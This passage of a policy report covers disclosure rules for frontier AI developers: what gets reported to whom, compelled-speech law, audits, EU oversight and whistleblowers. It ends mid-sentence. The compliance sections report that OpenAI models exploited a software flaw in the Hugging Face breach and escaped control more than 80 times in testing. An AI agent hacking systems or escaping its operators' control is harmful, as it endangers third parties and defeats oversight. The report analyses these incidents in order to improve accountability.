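However, the Paris call did not include every major government or AI developer. On the day it was issued, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. The Dutch version, published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Google and Meta could still exchange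 warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but the Chinese laboratories were not members.

The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which might include the procedures that testers use to attack models. Those procedures would help a small country without its own testing institute, but they would also help anyone who wanted to train a model to pass the tests. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", and most of the argument will probably be about what the term covers.

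Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals can easily defend warning each other about a security flaw, but agreeing that nobody will release a model until everyone has fixed the flaw looks more like collusion. Congress addressed a similar worry in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a temporary law that gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyberthreats. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting the warnings and forwarding them itself.

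### One finding, several reports

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detailed plan for dividing the information. Only governments would see details of development and deployment, such as a model's architecture, its training data and upcoming training runs. Information about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and to independent experts. An incident report could then describe what a model did without revealing how the company built it. Developers might also tell some government bodies more than others, for example by sending information about biological risks to a biosecurity agency and information about hacking risks to a cybersecurity agency.

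To protect reputations, the copies for competitors and experts could omit the developer's name, while governments would always see it. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers may guess the company from the tests it ran. They also propose that a developer receive reports only if it contributes them. This reciprocity gives companies a reason to join and is fair enough for research findings, but it is a bad rule for urgent warnings, because a careless company that contributes nothing may be the one whose model most needs fixing.

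The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the categories is hard to draw. In its appendix on biology, only governments receive evaluations of a model's skill at experimental design and laboratory procedure. Results on whether the model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen also go to competitors and experts. A single test could easily measure both. The plan also omits the public and the businesses that build on models. Three of the ten contributors worked on it at Google DeepMind, which may have led them to think more about trade secrets than about customers.

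Later proposals fill some of these gaps. In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested that one government coordinator receive all reports of dangerous capabilities and route each to the agencies that can defend against it. They borrowed the idea from software security, where the finder of a flaw normally tells the maker first and publishes after allowing time for a fix. Their proposal adds an order of disclosure, which Kolt and colleagues had left open. The 2026 proposal by Charnock and colleagues for internal models again includes the public among the recipients.

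### A worked example

Suppose a developer recruits 60 people with no biology training and sets them a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Half may use the model and half only a search engine. With the model, 18 of 30 succeed. Without it, 6 of 30 do. The difference and its 95% interval are

(0.60 − 0.20) ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 30 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 30) ≈ 0.40 ± 0.23.

The model therefore raises the success rate by between 17 and 63 percentage points. Even a 17-point increase would be substantial help. The developer has not yet released the model.

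| Recipient | Should get | Should not get | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies with biology experts | Full results and transcripts; the steps where the model helped most; access to the model | Training methods that have nothing to do with biology | Immediately |
| Safety regulator | Trial design, results, planned safeguards and the evidence that they work | Working instructions, unless a specialist on its staff needs them | Immediately |
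| Vetted researchers | The trial design and scores; a chance to repeat the trial and attack the safeguards on secure machines | Hazardous transcripts to take away | Before release |
| Other developers | The general type of task, the size of the effect and the safeguards that worked | Transcripts and training details | Once the agencies have agreed what is safe to share |
| Businesses building on the model | Which biology requests the filters block, and how to report a suspicious user | Ways around the filters | Before they get access |
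| The public | The fact that the model substantially helped novices in a trial relevant to biological weapons; the response; who checked it | The name of the task and anything that would help someone repeat it | At release |

This is stricter than the plan from Kolt and colleagues, which would give independent experts and participating competitors comparable information. A competitor needs to know that it should run such a trial on its own model, but it can run the trial without reading anyone else's transcripts.

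SB 53 would provide very little of this. The result is not a critical safety incident, so officials might first see it at release, in a public transparency report that can be redacted for public safety. Cal OES would hear earlier only if an internal-use summary covered the result. The statute doesn't require the developer to tell a biosecurity agency, so the officials best placed to respond could learn of it at the same time as the public. Most developers would probably tell the government anyway, but Representative Moran's bill would require them to report the result to the Commerce Department.

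The agencies should also be free to warn companies that make DNA to order. None of the plans above includes these companies, even though they can refuse suspicious customers.

### Whether publicity changes conduct

The most closely studied case is the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industrial plants must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, but the inventory does not require them to release less.

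Reported releases fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their emissions more than others in the same industry, so publicity seems to have changed what some managers did.

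How much it changed is less certain. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which would have reduced some emissions anyway. Madhu Khanna and colleagues found in 1998 that chemical companies under pressure from investors released less on site but shipped more waste elsewhere, so the total hardly changed. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the filings with readings from air monitors and found that the readings did not match the large cuts reported for lead and nitric acid. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold and stopped filing.

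AI developers could respond in similar ways, by moving risky work to internal models or by running fewer tests. Kolt and colleagues raise the possibility of fewer tests, and a law could guard against it by requiring developers to run tests as well as report the results.

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies and concluded that the successful ones become part of people's routines. Readers have to care about the information, understand it and receive it when they are making a choice. The company then has to notice that their choices have changed, and find it worthwhile to reduce the risk. A common example is the hygiene grade in Los Angeles restaurant windows, which diners see just before going in. One well-known study credited the grades with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues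 found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and pointed to a large salmonella outbreak shortly before the grades began. Disclosure may therefore have less effect than people think, even when a policy meets all of these conditions.

A hospital choosing a model could meet these conditions if system cards reported the same figures in the same place, but an ordinary chatbot user mostly cannot. Choosing a different chatbot also would not protect that user from an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Pressure on AI companies is more likely to come from investors, employees and legislators. In the chemical case, much of the pressure came from investors.

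Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure usually fails because people do not read it, do not understand it, and often do not want to make the decision themselves. They add that every new notice competes with the old ones for attention, and that legislators keep requiring disclosure because it costs the state little and offends almost nobody. The evidence supports at least their claim that people do not read disclosures. Yannis Bakos and colleagues tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement.

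Much of this argument concerns ordinary people facing an unfamiliar decision, and it is weaker when the reader is an expert. An evaluator at a government institute reads these filings regularly as part of the job and understands the statistics in them. Journalists and investors can also act on a document that the public ignores, which is roughly what happened with the toxics data.

Experts can be overloaded too, since nobody can study several 300-page system cards a month with equal care. Legislators may also treat a confidential filing as a solution when no official has the power or the time to respond to it. And the company chooses the wording, whoever the reader is. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people generally want advice more than data. For most customers, a one-page judgment from an expert who had read the system card would be more useful than the card.

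## What the law allows governments to compel

In the United States, a company can ask a court to strike down a disclosure law on the grounds that it forces the company to speak. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, and businesses have much of that protection. Developers can also argue that forcing them to publish a trade secret takes their property, or that federal law overrides a state's disclosure law.

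### Three tests for compelled speech

Courts choose among three tests, and that choice often decides the case, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). It lets a government make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test. The case involved an Ohio lawyer who had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might owe court costs.

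For other commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale, courts apply an intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most other laws that compel speech. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive this test.

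In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the lenient test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court ruled that the test did not apply because the notice went beyond uncontroversial facts about the clinics' own services. Judges have since disagreed about how much dispute makes a fact "controversial". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a warning about mobile-phone radiation in 2019. Later panels of the same court rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk.

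The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) to a California law that required social media companies to report twice a year on how their terms of service defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court considered the required reports non-commercial speech on fraught political topics, but suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

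The most useful precedent so far for frontier AI is a ruling on greenhouse gas disclosure. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place*, 2026). The court let the state require companies to publish the emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because it treated this requirement as a regulation of commercial speech that passed intermediate scrutiny. It found that a second requirement, to report climate-related financial risk, would probably fail strict scrutiny because the reports called for predictions about matters such as future legislation and value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

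The vote was 2–1, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). Judge Mark Bennett would also have blocked the requirement to disclose emissions, because he did not think information became commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. The ruling is preliminary, and the case has gone back to the trial court.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

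California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI's request for an injunction said the law gives competitors "a roadmap".

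Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between models, which probably makes them commercial speech. He seemed inclined to accept that they were factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied the intermediate test because the Supreme Court has mostly confined the lenient test to misleading advertising. He saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim.

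The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of the company, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups such as public internet data.

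Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a win for xAI could undo other laws, though that depends on the court's reasoning. SB 53 would be at risk if the court decides that facts about how a company built a model are not commercial speech. If the court only finds that 12 topics are too many, California could shorten the list.

No company appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois Act by early December 2026.

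### Which statements a state can safely require

Plain facts about a model are fairly safe to require developers to disclose, even publicly. A release date, a list of languages or the score from a test the developer has already run resembles the emissions figures, because it describes the company's own product and a customer could use it. Standard fields for the model version and the number of trials should be safe too. Requiring a score from a test whose validity experts dispute would be riskier for a state, since a judge might compare that to the glyphosate warning.

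The developer's own risk assessment is the item most open to legal challenge. SB 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their assessments of "catastrophic risk", a category the legislature defined, and much of any such assessment is prediction. In both respects the summaries resemble the climate-risk reports. California could answer that each developer sets its own thresholds and methods, and that whether a product might help someone build a weapon is closer to product safety than to politics. This is a decent argument, but the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar one in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned reports on the risks that online services pose to children. The court said the required report fell "well short" of satisfying strict scrutiny, as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The harms in that case came from content, which made the court worry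 about censorship. A developer would probably raise the same concern about its own reports, because a model's help with a weapon also arrives as text.

If a court did apply strict scrutiny, California's interest in preventing mass deaths would surely be compelling. California would have a harder time showing that the public needs to read the assessment, since the state could collect it privately or run its own tests.

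A justification for changing a safety plan falls between a fact and a risk assessment. The plan is an existing policy, and *X Corp.* suggests that a state may make a company publish its existing policies. The reasons for a change are opinions, but SB 53 does not prescribe them, and "the old safeguard cost too much" would arguably satisfy the law. The closest precedent is a federal rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares. In 2023 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, found that the rule passed the lenient test, although the court later threw it out for unrelated reasons.

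A confidential report to an agency does not force a company to say anything to its customers, but confidentiality does not fully protect a reporting requirement from legal challenge. In *NetChoice*, the court blocked a requirement to give the attorney general reports on risks to children, even though those reports were exempt from public release. SB 53's confidential summaries of risk from internal use could therefore be vulnerable too. Its incident reports are much safer legally because they mostly describe past events, as accident reports in other industries do. A short, factual, confidential report is the safest kind for a state to require, and asking for opinions makes the requirement more vulnerable.

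Lawyers disagree mainly about how far the lenient test extends beyond correcting misleading advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about products. xAI wants strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold think AI transparency laws remain viable but advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to tie each item to the product.

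The outcome can also depend on which federal appeals court hears the case. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has applied the lenient test to laws with other aims since 2001, when it upheld Vermont's labeling requirement for lamps containing mercury. The same provision in the RAISE Act and SB 53 could therefore be lawful in New York and unlawful in California until the Supreme Court settles the matter.

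### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court decided that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and it objected when Congress allowed the agency to use and publish the data.

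Whether publishing Monsanto's data could be a taking depended on what the government had promised when the company filed it. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so publishing data filed in those years could be a taking. The law gave no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 companies filed data to get permission to sell, knowing that the agency might disclose it. Even for data filed between 1972 and 1978, Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and could only seek compensation afterwards.

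The legislature promised in SB 53 to keep incident reports out of public records. By this reasoning, if a later legislature published the old reports, a developer could cite that promise and seek compensation for any trade secrets in them. Lawmakers who expect to publish such reports eventually should put the release date in the original statute.

It is less clear whether a state can make disclosure a condition of selling a model at all. Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, whereas a developer needs no permit to offer a chatbot. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins was not a special benefit like Monsanto's registration. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) defends AB 2013 as the equivalent of an ingredient label. That comparison is awkward here because in 2002 another appeals court struck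 down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. But the Massachusetts law required full lists, while AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary".

xAI has a reasonable complaint about timing, since AB 2013 covers models released as far back as January 2022, more than two years before it passed. Its difficulty is evidence. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but criticised the company's "generalized, abstract" pleading, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without suing, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, which makes it harder for xAI to say that compliance destroys secrets. A claim against SB 53's published documents would be weaker still, because developers may redact trade secrets from them.

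The EU deals with the problem mostly by restricting what officials may do with a filing. The AI Act requires them to protect trade secrets and source code, and to delete data they no longer need. EU staff remain bound by professional secrecy after they leave. Outsiders can still request documents under the EU's access rules. The institution holding them must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release a drug company's clinical study report because the company had not shown specifically how publication would harm it. Marking an entire file "confidential" therefore may not prevent its release.

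### Federal power over state laws

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and so can an agency acting within powers that Congress has given it. President Trump's order of December 2025 therefore told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list, by 11 March 2026, "onerous" state laws, including those that may compel disclosure unconstitutionally. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was then to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state laws.

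There were few results by June. The task force began work in January, but Commerce had missed its deadline. As the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, complained, the FCC's deadline runs from the Commerce list, so that delay matters for the FCC too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also more than two months late with a statement on which state laws its rules override. Even if the FCC acts, a court might well question whether a communications regulator has authority over AI models.

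The foundation credits the task force with one win, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued over that law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decides on an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. This agreement is not a court ruling, and other states can learn little about safety reporting from a case about discrimination. Colorado's law was the only state law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

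Congress could expressly override the states' frontier laws, as the draft Great American AI Act would. A federal law that does not mention state laws usually leaves them in force, unless a company cannot obey both or the state law obstructs the federal one. Representative Moran's incident-reporting bill would probably not displace New York's 72-hour deadline without a clause expressly overriding it, because a developer could meet both that and the bill's seven-day deadline by filing within 72 hours. The First Amendment also binds Congress, so the proposed AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, under which the FTC would set disclosure rules for training data, could face the same free-speech arguments as AB 2013.

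Under SB 53, a developer may follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting only after Cal OES has adopted a regulation naming that standard. The developer must declare that it will follow the federal standard, and breaking that standard also violates SB 53. The clause does not require developers to send their federal reports to California. Cal OES could therefore approve a federal standard and stop receiving incident reports, so it should insist on copies before approving one.

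### Powers that governments already have

A government can also demand information from AI companies under laws that do not mention AI. The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries, and in 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI.

The legal bar for such a demand is low. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said an agency may investigate a company just to confirm that it is obeying the law. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific and seek relevant information. A subpoena for existing documents also mostly avoids the compelled-speech problem, because the company does not have to write anything new. The subpoena can cover internal emails and test logs that SB 53 does not require developers to file.

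The FTC can order companies to write special reports even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions to children. It could already use the same power to ask every frontier developer about safety incidents.

These powers are a poor replacement for regular reporting. The FTC's questions have to fit its mandate, which covers a false safety claim much more clearly than a risk from a model that no consumer has used. The agency keeps most of what it collects confidential, so the public may learn nothing unless the agency brings a case. It also chooses whom to question, and that choice can be abused. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to the watchdog group Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. A reporting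 duty that applies to every large developer on the same schedule gives officials less opportunity to single out a critic.

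## Checking that filings are complete and true

A state with the legal power to demand a report still has to check that it is complete and true. Nearly all the evidence is inside the company, so officials rely on outsiders with access, such as auditors and investigators, and on the company's employees.

### How a filing can fail

| Failure | Example | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A developer never reports a break-in by its model | The victim or an outside researcher announces it first |
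| Late | A developer reports an incident 40 days after its engineers found it | Internal messages predate the claimed discovery |
| Selective | A system card includes nine reassuring tests and omits a tenth | The company's logs list a test that the card lacks |
| Vague | A framework promises "appropriate" safeguards | No record could ever prove a breach |
| False | A developer describes a test environment as sealed when it has internet access | Network logs record outside traffic |
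| True of another version | The scores come from an earlier snapshot of the model | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released weights do not match |

An official can spot vague wording, and sometimes a missing document, by reading the filing. The other failures usually show up only in company records. A mismatched fingerprint often has a harmless explanation, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint, but it gives the checker a reason to ask what the company altered after testing.

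### False statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Because the bans cover misleading statements, the state can challenge a selective document even if every sentence in it is true. A wrong release date or list of languages falls outside both bans, so to challenge one, the state would have to argue that the transparency report was not "compliant".

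The California Legislature exempted a developer's statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer writes that its test environment has no internet access. If its engineers tested the connection but missed a hidden route, the exception probably applies. If nobody tested it, the statement was hardly reasonable, even if the writer was sincere. Without some such exception, companies would write as little as possible about uncertain risks.

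The exception covers only statements. A developer that breaks its own framework cannot rely on it, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. The bans also generate no evidence, so they help only after somebody has found a record that contradicts the company. (Proving falsity in court is a separate difficulty.)

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Levi and colleagues, the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must examine both the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements. A developer that skips the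 audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

The list of deviations should be more useful than the overall verdict, because an auditor could find that a company "substantially" complied when it performed 40 minor duties but missed the one major duty.

Law firms disagree about how much of the report the developer must publish and whether state officials will receive it automatically. Levi and colleagues write that the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a published "high-level summary", with copies of the report going to the two offices only on request.

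An auditor can check a long system card by sampling. Suppose 5% of the figures in a card are wrong and the auditor traces 60 of them, chosen at random, back to the original logs. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

An auditor can find false figures by checking the card against the company's logs, but this won't reveal a test that the company left out. To find omissions, the auditor has to pick tests from the logs and look for them in the card.

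#### Who pays the auditor

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring. But the developer hires the auditor, who will want to be hired again the following year.

In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different way of choosing and paying pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. Illinois could also assign auditors and pay them from a central fund, though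 at first it might have very few qualified ones.

Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed Illinois's audit duty because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them and that the law will create demand for auditors. New York's legislature had passed a similar duty but dropped it after months of negotiation. The trade groups were right that standards are missing. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier models. The state agency could help by publishing guidance before 2028, as the NYU centre suggests.

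### California's two auditor laws

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit.

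An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so they could start job talks as soon as that work ends.

The most useful clause in AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including any material gaps in the evidence or access they received. A reader can then tell whether an auditor who reported no problems had seen very little. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it or send it to the state.

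SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The same agency must by 1 January 2028 set criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They may charge market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant funding changes.

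The version that legislators considered in July would have set up a state commission to write "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has neither, so California may end up with accredited experts but no agreed level of safety for them to certify. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

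A developer still has one legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

### Auditing a company against its own plan

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that Illinois's audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. Critics could reasonably conclude that a clean audit proves little about safety.

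Suppose company A promises that two outside teams will attack every model before release, and does this for nine models out of ten. Company B promises to consider outside testing where appropriate, and tests nothing. Only A's audit report would list a deviation, so a customer who compared only the audit results would wrongly choose B, even though A does more testing.

Some of the failures in 2026 happened because a company didn't do what it intended, and audits are good at finding such mistakes. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did. An auditor who tried to open a web page from inside that test environment would have found the problem in minutes. The Hugging Face breach would have been harder to prevent this way, because OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw. An auditor might still have asked why staff let the test run continue after an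 alert.

Such an audit is therefore good evidence that a company carries out its plan, but it is evidence of safety only to the extent that the plan is good. Illinois could make the reports more informative by asking auditors to list every commitment that was too vague to test. Company B would still get a clean report, but the report would list many such commitments.

### What the EU can check

The EU's AI Office can examine models as well as documents. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The Office can first demand documents. If these are insufficient, or if the EU's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if needed. It can then require the provider to fix a violation or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model.

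Testing the model catches errors that a document review would miss. If a provider reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, an evaluator can send the same requests and count the refusals. An evaluator can also test the version currently sold, which would show whether the filed results describe an earlier one.

The Office prefers to start with compliance dialogues. Under the Act, a provider may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk during a formal dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This is quicker than litigation, and it suits a field where both sides are still working out what the rules mean. But the case can end without a finding, so other companies may never learn whether the original conduct was illegal.

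Dialogue also takes less staff time than a formal case, which matters for a small office. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Formal cases are slow even for experienced teams. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data. During a case of that length, a frontier developer would replace the model under investigation several times.

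By early December, four months after these powers took effect, the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a formal finding against any provider of a general-purpose model.

### Employees who report wrongdoing

An employee may be the first to notice that a filing omits something. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

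Critics object that the law protects too few people. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who maintains servers and notices that a monitoring tool has been off for a week may not. Contractors do not appear to qualify.

The law's defenders can partly answer this criticism by pointing to section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 preserves. That section protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. It would protect the server engineer if switching off the tool broke the company's framework, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. But if the framework were vague about monitoring, there might be no violation to report. The engineer could then report only a danger, and SB 53 protects only covered employees who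 do that. The critics are therefore right about conduct that is dangerous but legal, and a company can keep more dangerous conduct legal by promising less in its framework.

Illinois also protects contractors and affiliates, according to Crowell & Moring. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further. Since August 2026, it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, former staff and job applicants.

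From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information every year about employees' reports. Very few reports could mean either that companies behave well or that staff don't trust the system.

### The compliance record so far

No court or agency appears to have publicly found that any developer violated SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. There have been several allegations, nearly all against OpenAI.

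The first allegation came in February from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

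OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, and that this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

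An investigator would have to determine what OpenAI's framework required on the day of release. If it required the safeguards regardless of the model's autonomy, the good-faith exception would not protect OpenAI even if it sincerely read the framework differently, because the exception covers only statements. The investigator would also have to determine whether the "clarification" materially changed the framework, since SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify material changes. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public action on the complaint appears to have followed.

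The Hugging Face breach drew a much stronger response. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states told OpenAI in a letter that it "may have violated" consumer-protection and privacy laws. They also instructed it to preserve evidence and not to punish whistleblowers. In late September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

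California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and its testing a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and no court has ruled on either side's claims.

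News reports of the complaint mention claims of unfair competition and public nuisance but none under SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 allows only fines in a case like this, while the state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits. Cal OES had also said publicly that the breach was not reportable, which would have made it awkward to sue over a missing incident report.

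Bonta learned a lot by asking OpenAI directly, and he subpoenaed the company in the autumn. But his office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### What a $1 million fine can do

For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is

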